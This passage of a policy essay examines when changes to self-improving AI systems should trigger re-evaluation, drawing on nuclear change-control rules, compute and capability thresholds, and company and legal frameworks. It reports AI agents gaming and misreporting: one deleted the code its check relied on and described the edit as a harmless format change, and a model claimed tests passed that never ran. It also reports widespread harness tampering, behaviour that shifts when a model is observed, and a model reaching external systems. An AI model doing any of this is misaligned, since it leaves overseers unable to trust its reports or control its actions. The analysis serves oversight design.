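After finding the drift, the developer could follow the approach NRC staff took to degraded equipment and either restore the approved state promptly or evaluate the new one as a change. Restoring an agent may take more than deleting the bad notes. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites research in which harmful skills that an agent had derived from its records remained after those records were removed. Going back to a saved copy is safer, but the agent loses everything useful it has learned since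 then.

Ferrario describes a hospital triage system that gradually changes through a series of deliberate edits. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a feature that explains each decision by showing what would have reversed it. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that it is still the same system. But clinicians find that the explanations have become useless, and many want a full reassessment.

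A baseline that recorded only accuracy would show no change here. Under Ferrario's criterion, a system stays the same only if its function, trustworthiness profile and overall level of trustworthiness all stay the same. The new constraints and explanations alter the profile, so this is a new system unless the provider had planned for them in advance. The criterion detects the change, but it is too strict to use as a threshold because, taken literally, it would count any change in the overall level as creating a new system. Combining many requirements into one level also lets a gain in accuracy hide a loss in explanation quality. A separate limit for each requirement would avoid both problems.

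### Why a new method of analysis needs approval

An operator can also change how it measures the system without changing the system, so the 1999 rule controls methods of analysis as well as equipment.

The NRC's best example concerns damping, a measure of how quickly a vibrating pipe loses energy. A plant's report uses damping of 0.5% to calculate the stress an earthquake would put on safety-related pipes, and the licensee wants to use 2%. More damping reduces the pipe's response to the shaking, which lowers the calculated stress. A textbook formula gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If the ground shakes steadily at a pipe's natural frequency, the pipe's motion builds up to about 1/(2ζ) times the ground's, where ζ is the damping ratio. That is 100 times at 0.5% and 25 times at 2%. Earthquakes are short and irregular, so the real difference is smaller, but higher damping still reduces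 the motion.

Suppose the stress limit is 100 units and the pipe's calculated stress is 90 under the old assumption. The licensee wants to attach a heavier valve, which would raise the stress by a fifth, to 108. That is over the limit, so the NRC would have to review the valve. But if the licensee could first adopt 2% damping on its own authority, the calculated stress might drop to 60. With the same pipe, valve and earthquake, the stress would then rise to only 72, and the valve would appear to need no review.

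The NRC closes this route by requiring approval for the new damping value. The rule's exemptions for altered methods are narrow. A licensee can alter a method without approval if the new results are "conservative", meaning closer to the limit, or "essentially the same" as the old ones. Results are essentially the same if the difference is within the analysis's margin of error and doesn't affect whether the plant meets a limit. Where that isn't obvious, the licensee can run both methods on identical plant conditions and compare the results. A licensee that switches to an already approved method must adopt all of it. If that method allowed 2% damping alongside some stricter assumptions, the licensee could not use the 2% without those assumptions.

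In another of the NRC's examples, the licensee wants to stop allowing for measurement error. Suppose a temperature gauge is accurate to within five degrees, and the analysis cautiously starts five degrees above the reading. The licensee would need approval to start from the reading itself, because how an analysis treats uncertainty is part of the method and this change would give a more favorable result. If the licensee instead installs a gauge accurate to within two degrees, it may use two degrees in the analysis and judge the new gauge by the other seven criteria, because the error of a particular gauge is an input, meaning a fact about the plant.

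The same division works for AI evaluations:

| | Nuclear plant | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Method | damping value, treatment of measurement error, assumptions in the software | scoring rubric, attempts allowed per question, rule for dropping faulty questions |
| Input | flow rates, pipe dimensions, accuracy of the installed gauge | the model's answers, its running time, the number of questions it answered |

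AI has a close counterpart to the gauge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) allows for luck by scoring an agent on a low estimate of its pass rate, typically the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures) distribution. An agent that passes 8 tasks out of 10 scores about 0.53 by this rule. A developer that switched to the raw pass rate would report 0.80 for the same agent, which is equivalent to ignoring the gauge's error. If the agent instead took 100 tasks and passed 80, its score under the original rule would rise to about 0.73. That gain is legitimate because the larger test measures the agent more precisely, as a better gauge would.

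### Agents that defeated the check

Self-improving agents have changed their own measurements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers tested each change on coding problems. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive and had it study the logs of its own attempts, propose an improvement and implement it. The archive kept every new version that could still edit code. The underlying language model stayed fixed, so only the scaffold around it changed.

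The best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, compared with 20% for the original. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Much of this improvement was genuine. When the researchers ran both scaffolds with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model behind the agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one log, it wrote that six software tests had passed when it had run none. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this problem. To measure progress, they had the agent's code record special markers whenever it used a tool, and a checking function then searched the model's own text for the same markers. A match meant the model had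 imitated a tool call. Scores ranged from 0 to 2 and were averaged over three tasks.

Over 150 rounds, agent 96 reached 1.67 with real improvements, and its lineage had tried approaches such as deleting invented tool results. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checking function had nothing to find.

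A comment in the edited code describes the change as using a "structured format" in place of text markers. A reviewer relying on this description might have screened out the edit as housekeeping, but it disabled the test. The researchers had hidden the checking function from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when they left it visible. Hiding the function was not enough, because the agent could edit the log the function searched. The protected part of a system must therefore include both the test and everything it reads.

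One agent in one run shows that this can happen, but not how often. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for similar edits in the published records of five self-improving systems. They use "harness" for the code that runs an agent and scores, selects and records its versions. They count an edit as tampering if it breaks any of seven obligations, such as that a record must match the event it describes or that no required test may be missing. A language model auditor found tampering in 63.1% of iterations of the Darwin Gödel Machine and 73.6% of iterations of HyperAgents, a successor that also handles tasks other than coding. Across the other three systems, the figure ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%. The tampering often persisted in the ancestry of the best agent.

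These percentages are probably too high. Wang and colleagues measured the auditor's accuracy by planting their own edits in real code changes. When it had to find the tampering itself, the auditor caught 74.9% of the planted cases and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. But an iteration can contain many edits. With ten harmless edits and independent errors, the auditor would raise at least one false alarm in about 48% of iterations. The definition also counts edits whether or not they raised the score, so the 63.1% is not a share of fake improvements. Still, the auditor missed a quarter of the planted tampering, and false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the highest rates. Tampering looks common enough that a developer should expect it in any long run.

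Better tests can't remove the problem completely. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can accept exactly the changes that improve a system, even when "better" means only that a program stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input. For example, a proposer that can predict the gate, the program that accepts or rejects changes, can write a change that first works out what the gate will decide about it. The change then behaves badly if the gate will accept it and well if the gate will reject it, so either decision is wrong.

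The paper also constructs a chain of updates in which each step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. A coding agent could do something like this if, at each step, it memorised the answer to one more test question and broke a feature that no question covers.

The theorem rules out a perfect gate but allows a cautious one, which rejects some good changes in order to avoid bad ones. A change-control threshold can be cautious because it can send doubtful cases to a reviewer instead of rejecting them outright.

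### Putting the evaluator out of reach

Some developers of self-improving systems have made it impossible for the agent to edit the evaluator. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, an open system for running AI agents. The system can propose changes to its own safety policy, but only in a restricted format. The format has terms for policy rules, such as a risk threshold or a blocked category of action, but none for the tests or the code that judges proposals, so the system cannot express a proposal to change them.

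A proposal that makes the policy stricter can take effect automatically once it passes the tests, but one that loosens the policy always needs human approval. The system determines which kind it is from the rules themselves and ignores the proposer's description. It also compares each proposal's predicted effect with the measured one and closes the proposal if the prediction was wrong. In a demonstration, the system lowered the risk score at which it notifies a person from 0.80 to 0.59, and the change took effect without human approval because it made the policy stricter.

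A later version also improves its own abilities, under a fixed gate that accepts only verified gains. In one run, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that only sounded more confident and another that had got worse.

Soni also tests each checker on deliberately broken versions of the system, which it has to catch, because passing a checker that never fails anything is no evidence that the system works. Any developer could copy this practice with little effort by slipping known bad changes into the queue.

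The evidence for the whole design is thin. Soni produced all the results himself, the accuracy gain comes from one run, and the formal checks cover simplified models (72 to 291 states) that leave out the learned components. Soni acknowledges these limits and that showing containment in the specification does not verify the full program.

The approach also depends on proposals having a narrow format and a clear direction. It is obvious which direction makes a notification threshold stricter, but often not which changes make a grader stricter. A grader that rejects more answers may also reject unusual correct ones, and training will then discourage them. The NRC is more careful with the design limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material, and wants to review any change to those limits, even a more cautious one.

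An agent that writes ordinary code can express almost anything, so its developer has to rely on permissions instead of a restricted format. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), a self-improving research agent works in an isolated container without the grading code, private test questions or passwords. If an edit changes even one byte of a protected file, the system rejects it before grading. The system also holds any modification with a suspiciously large gain until someone has reviewed it. Such a rule might have flagged Agent 114, which reached a perfect score after two modifications.

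The main remaining weakness was in the tests the operator had written. Agents could exploit two of them for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. Locking an evaluator keeps an agent from making it worse, but also preserves any mistakes it already had.

### When the tests go stale

Developers need to revise their tests for other reasons too. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, developers can't use it to tell a good change from a useless one. Agents that train against the same questions for long enough learn the quirks of those questions, and models may also learn to recognise the test. Iacob and colleagues argue that fixed evaluation limits self-improving agents for such reasons, and in their Red Queen Gödel Machine the evaluators improve along with the agents.

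The system tightly controls changes to its evaluator. The search runs in periods called epochs, and a single frozen evaluator grades every agent within an epoch. During that time, the system develops rival evaluators and scores them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as code changes that human projects accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on that set. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because old and new scores are not comparable.

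The comparison between evaluators is uncertain. If each estimated score is within η of the true one, a replacement that appears better than its predecessor could be worse by up to 2η. For example, if estimates are accurate to within two percentage points, the replacement could be up to four points worse.

The results support this controlled renewal. On DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, the best agent from the search with an evolving evaluator passed 82.1% of the questions held back from the search, against 75.0% for the best agent from a search with fixed evaluation. Both searches used the same fixed tests, and the evolving evaluator was a code reviewer that gave the agents extra feedback, so the gap does not show that the fixed tests were bad. The system also kept its scoring code and known answers fixed, so the agents never controlled the final standard. Freezing the known answers while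 letting the graders change may be a good compromise if people add new examples from time to time.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* suggests comparing a new grader with the old one by running both on the same frozen candidates and checking each against a protected reference.

Suppose the developer has 200 saved answers, and the old and new graders disagree on 30 of them. The new grader accepts 24 that the old one rejected and rejects 6 that the old one accepted, so the pass rate rises by nine points. Experts who have not seen either grader's verdicts then mark the 30 answers. If they agree with the new grader on 26, the revision is a repair. If they find that 20 of the 24 newly accepted answers are wrong, the revision has loosened the test. The pass rate is the same in both cases. The experts should also mark a sample of the other 170 answers, because both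 graders may make the same mistake.

The developer has to rescore the approved model with a new grader before using that grader on a new model. If the approved model scored 70% with the old grader and its proposed replacement scores 74% with the new one, the four-point difference could come entirely from the change of grader. For the same reason, an agent should not be able to submit a new grader and a new model as one change. The NRC likewise agreed with commenters that a licensee should treat a new method as a separate change.

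All of this takes experts' time whenever a test needs updating, and fast-moving developers will update their tests often. That would create the kind of burden that the NRC's 2026 proposal on methods is meant to reduce.

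## Choosing what triggers an evaluation

Once a developer has written down its baseline and locked its tests, it must decide when to run them again. Running every test after every edit would exhaust the experts who check the results, but testing only before a public release would miss months of internal use by staff and agents. Companies and lawmakers therefore rely on evaluation triggers, which are measurable events that require a developer to retest a model.

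A trigger requires the developer to produce new evidence about a model, but unlike a change-control threshold, it doesn't by itself require anyone independent to approve a change. Most triggers depend on how much compute went into training, how long ago the last evaluation took place, how capable the model is, or how much work AI does without people.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A developer can estimate it from the number of chips and the run's planned length, so a compute threshold can trigger an evaluation before the model exists. Compute is also fairly easy to audit, which probably explains its appeal to lawmakers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's training figures, describes 10²⁶ operations as the core threshold for safety duties in both California's SB 53 and New York's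 RAISE Act.

Counting training operations doesn't account for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from a third of the operations, a developer can train a much stronger model without using more compute. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the increase in compute by the gain in efficiency. A run with twice the operations and twice the efficiency of an earlier run has four times its effective compute.

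In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published training data that the company had kept secret. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. Compute still matters a great deal in Kaplan's account, but developers spend much of it on experiments and synthetic data.

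A trigger of 10²⁶ operations could therefore miss some of the world's strongest models, though it may still catch the largest. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which the developer rewards good answers. A reply in the same thread points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models to have used more. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. That would help for a while, but if efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years.

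Effective compute would reflect such gains, but it is harder to measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a design called mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as the standard design at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a developer adopts it and also uses 1.5 times as much compute, effective compute rises 1.65-fold by the small-scale measurement and sixfold by the large-scale one. Only the large-scale measurement would set off a fourfold trigger, so a developer could avoid the trigger by measuring at small scale.

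Effective compute can also miss gains from reinforcement learning. Researchers commonly gauge efficiency by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. 凤凰网 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, so this measure showed no change between June 2024 and February 2025. But their scores on AECI, an internal Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks, rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

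Some researchers would count all the compute a company spends on making AI more capable, instead of the compute in one run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their compute, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that the share for capabilities research then be capped. The paper roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. The disclosed figures would show how fast changes are likely to arrive, but not which change needs testing.

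Companies could also evade such a cap by relabelling their work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies do this. They accept that it will count some harmless work as capabilities research, because they think missing real capabilities research is worse.

### Elapsed time

A time trigger fires a set number of months after the last evaluation. It needs no technical judgement, and it covers improvements that nobody thought to count, such as better tools or prompts. But the interval stays the same however much the model has changed, so a developer can make a large change the day after an evaluation and run the result untested for almost the whole interval.

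Short intervals also have drawbacks. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, required evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) admits on the policy's update page that it finished one round three days late. Some of its evaluations also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic found that the schedule made its teams favour frequent over thorough testing, and in October 2024 it doubled the interval to six months.

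That revision required Anthropic to repeat its full assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after pretraining. The second condition would have covered the Sonnet models, whose gains didn't show up in pretraining loss.

The two conditions complement each other because they trigger evaluations at different rates of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates a normal year of progress with a threefold rise in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, which together make a ninefold "effective scaleup". At that pace, effective compute takes about seven and a half months to grow fourfold, so the six-month condition triggers an evaluation first. If progress doubles in speed, fourfold growth takes under four months, so the compute condition triggers one first. At this faster pace, with the time condition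 alone, effective compute would grow ninefold before the next test, compared with threefold at the normal pace.

### Measured capability

A capability trigger fires when a model passes a set level on a test. It is closest to what people worry about, but it fires later than a compute trigger because the developer must first have a model to test.

Pretraining loss gives the earliest reading. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. As a single number, loss would cover a broad range of abilities, including some nobody has yet tested for, and developers could measure it before the potentially risky stage of reinforcement learning.

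Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly because it is blind to that later stage. OpenAI's own models show the problem, according to 凤凰网:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, a much more capable model. METR also found that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The rise in capability scores has not sped up nearly as much.

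Kaplan adds that developers could make loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining. Customers care about capabilities rather than pretraining loss, so a developer that wanted a low score on a broad capability index would have to sell a worse product or misreport the result. This argument is weaker for an internal model with no customers, because the developer could test it with few attempts or poor tools and report a low score that is accurate for those conditions.

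A limit on pretraining alone might also push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model bad behaviour. Anthropic gave four recent models the same post-training, and their misalignment scores in automated audits fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). This is weak evidence because the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed.

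Developers also need a rule for when failures seen in use trigger a new evaluation, since planned tests can only cover failures that someone has already imagined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that OpenAI trained to work on long tasks. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

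A capability trigger doesn't work well when the developer cannot tell whether a model has reached it, and this is a particular problem for AI research ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in its policy, but wrote that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

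### How much AI does without people

A developer can base the trigger on what it lets a model do rather than on the model's tested ability. The developer might use the share of research that AI leads, the permissions agents hold, or the number of steps no person approves. Anthropic proposes that companies publish three such measurements: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the companies allocate compute.

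These triggers fire at very different times. A developer knows about a new permission before granting it, so it can run an evaluation first. It can estimate AI's share of the work only after some of the work is done. A speed-up in overall progress appears last, after several models.

Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research depends partly on that last and slowest sign. The company will treat the threshold as crossed in either of two cases:

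- Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- There is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automated research.

For the second case, Anthropic would have to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest rate it saw over an extended period without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

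Anthropic has revised this definition twice in 2026. In April it clarified that it meant a doubling of progress, not of researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic argues that a slowdown from other causes might continue to offset AI's contribution. The definition is reasonable as a warning of runaway progress, but it has a serious gap as a trigger for reviewing changes, because AI could make nearly all the changes to a model while progress continued at its usual speed.

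It is also hard to tell what caused a jump in capabilities. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that has continued into late 2026, compares two such jumps. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and many people credit coding agents. But each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If that is right, Anthropic's doubling is weak evidence that automation sped up its progress.

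Outsiders can't settle the matter because, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on private evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's October assessment found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to combine it.

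Triggers based on an agent's permissions are easier to check, because a developer can look up whether the agent may start a training run or edit a grader. They can still fail if people approve whatever the agent proposes, since the records would show human control that doesn't exist. They also miss dangerous changes that people make themselves.

### Separating routine development from self-improvement

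Since AI already helps with most research at the largest companies, a trigger for any AI involvement would fire constantly. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has started a project on this problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can be harmless in one and not in another. For example, an agent that suggests faster training code to an engineer is doing routine work. The developer changes the configuration, but not the model, by letting the same agent write the code, start the run, grade the result and choose the next experiment.

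虎嗅网's Chinese article *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI begins to build itself", 2026) turns this idea into a scale. It criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for basing their proposals on capability and catastrophic risk without dividing the self-improvement loop into steps. Its own scale has five: the system identifies its weaknesses, proposes improvements, implements them, independently evaluates the new version, and repeats the process with less and less human help. By this standard, the article finds only partial self-improvement in the systems made public by July 2026.

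The article proposes five tiers of control:

| Tier | What the AI does | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolate the system and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and modifies structures | Limit its resources and permissions, and submit to external testing |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | Obtain a special licence and undergo continuous audits |
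| 5 | Completes the full loop | Never run it unsupervised, use the strictest safeguards, and submit experiments to joint international evaluation |

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve generates candidate algorithms and keeps the ones that score best, but people write the scoring function in advance, so it would probably be in tier 2. HyperAgents can modify the part of itself that makes modifications, so it would probably belong in tier 3, even though its underlying model stays fixed.

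Tier 4 would be hard to apply because two inspectors could reasonably disagree about a company's tier. In August, for example, Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research but collaborated on most of the rest. The boundary between tiers 2 and 3 is clearer because it depends on whether a system can change its goal or structure, which its permissions would show.

The proposal also includes four "gates" that restrict a system's self-modification, resources, role in evaluation and deployment. The evaluation gate is the most useful for change control. It keeps one system from carrying out every stage of the loop, so an agent that wrote a change could not also judge it. The deployment gate requires people to approve all major changes, but a change-control threshold still has to define which changes are major.

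### What the companies' policies require

Anthropic no longer uses the fourfold trigger. Version 3.4 of its policy, effective from 8 July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, as well as internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. These internal models include, at a minimum, any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

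Between these reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the model could pose a greater risk, regardless of when staff began using it. A model could therefore work on its successor for weeks before anyone outside the company sees an analysis.

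The policy requires little prior review of the kind that nuclear plants face. The chief executive and another senior official approve the risk report. Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report is significantly redacted, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers, who comment on the report but can't block the model. The first version of the policy, in 2023, had a firmer consequence, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put the necessary protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

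OpenAI's newest rules, published in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026, divide a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically, and staff can halt the output of any research job within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

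This kind of trigger is practical because moving a model to a new group of users is a deliberate act, so nobody has to estimate effective compute to know that a review is due. However, it misses changes within a stage. If staff have been using a model for two months and an agent then changes its tools or memory, the change doesn't trigger a review because the model still has the same users.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The trigger would come during development, when a reviewer could still change the reward. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

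OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework sets capability levels. In its April 2025 version, a model reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reached "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research. Signs of this included an agent better than human research scientists, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

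Those levels may change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed its approach in a similar way. The first version, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version set two levels for AI research. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost.

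The three companies define full automation similarly but acceleration differently. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of progress, the one in OpenAI's 2025 framework is a fivefold speed-up, and Google's is a substantial speed-up. The same research programme could cross one company's threshold and fall well short of another's.

### What the laws cover

California's SB 53 counts the operations in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If the total exceeds 10²⁶, the model is a frontier model, and its developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the model or a "substantially modified" version, a phrase the law doesn't define. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law therefore covers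 unreleased models, but only above 10²⁶ operations.

GovAI points out that both SB 53 and the RAISE Act draw on the companies' own frameworks. This makes voluntary commitments easier to enforce, but a company's legal obligations then depend partly on the trigger it chooses, and a vague trigger reduces them.

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This rule assigns responsibility and was not designed to detect dangerous changes. An agent could retrain a model on a small set of harmful examples using far less compute than the threshold.

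The EU's Code of Practice adds a time trigger and a capability trigger for a developer's own models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes how OpenAI intends to comply. OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. The integration condition would cover some changes to an agent's scaffold, which never count toward compute triggers. But EU duties mainly apply to models on the EU market, and it is less clear how far they apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

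OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the California and EU rules, uses legal compute thresholds, but the company's *Preparedness Framework* does not. A developer may therefore have to apply two sets of triggers to the same model.

Internal models are a large part of the problem. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on AECI, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. An internal model from August already had almost the same pretraining loss as Fable 5.2. A trigger tied to release would have missed the period when these models could most influence their successors.

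Kaplan proposes combining pretraining loss as an early warning, capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. Kaplan also supports a cooling-off period, in which a developer would wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit on self-improvement among the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants in legislation.

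The cooling-off period is the most useful of these for change control because it would give an independent reviewer time to evaluate a successor between its training and its first use. AI developers' current rules mostly require evidence at about the time a model enters use, and sometimes only afterwards.

### One successor under each rule

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Four months later, it trains a successor from scratch with 6 × 10²⁵, which is 1.5 times as much. Better algorithms, some of them written by the first model, make the new run three times as efficient, so the successor has 4.5 times the effective compute. The developer plans to release the successor to staff immediately and to the public two months later.

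| Rule | How it applies | New evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 6 × 10²⁵ operations is below 10²⁶ | No |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 6 × 10²⁵ operations is above 10²⁵ | Yes, for release in the EU |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 4.5 is below 6, but more than three months have passed | Only if there were three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4.5 is above 4 | Yes |
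| Anthropic, July 2026 | no fixed number | Yes, if Anthropic judges the model significantly more capable or risky |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | the model moves to staff, then to the public | Yes, before each move |

The successor has 4.5 times the effective compute but is too small to count as a frontier model under the two American laws, even though matching it with the old algorithms would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. The result under Anthropic's 2024 rule depends on the efficiency estimate. With 1.5 times the compute, the efficiency gain has to be at least 2.67 to reach the fourfold trigger, so a developer that measured a gain of 2.5 would not have had to test the model again until the time condition required it.

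The EU's one-third rule doesn't apply to a successor that the original model's developer trained from scratch. It can apply when another company trains the original model further. If that company uses half as much compute as the original training, which is more than a third, it becomes the provider of a new model. A quarter as much would not make it one, even if the extra training made the model three times as efficient.

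The successor could also count towards Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the policy's example of normal progress, effective compute grows about 2.1-fold in four months, or about 4.3-fold at double the rate. The successor's 4.5-fold rise in four months is slightly faster than the doubled rate, but over eight months the same rise would have been almost exactly normal. One fast successor would not be enough to cross the threshold, because Anthropic would also have to find a plausible link to automation and expect further acceleration.

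The rules in the table all apply to the finished successor. Its threefold gain in efficiency might have come from 40 edits to the training code, each worth less than 3%, and none of those edits alone would have triggered an evaluation under any of these rules.

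## Whether a small modification has a small effect

A threshold based on size assumes that the effect of a change grows with its size, so a developer can handle small changes itself and save its reviewers for large ones. Compute triggers depend on this assumption, and so would a rule that exempted edits below a certain number of lines or training examples. The 40 edits in the last example fit it well, since each made training slightly more efficient, but other modifications don't fit it at all.

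Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a specialised dataset. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read), then fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. The fine-tuning covers 3 million tokens, one five-millionth of the original training. If each token takes the same amount of compute, the fine-tuning would have to be over 1.6 million times longer to exceed the EU's threshold for a new model, which is one-third of the original training compute.

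### Training on a narrow flaw

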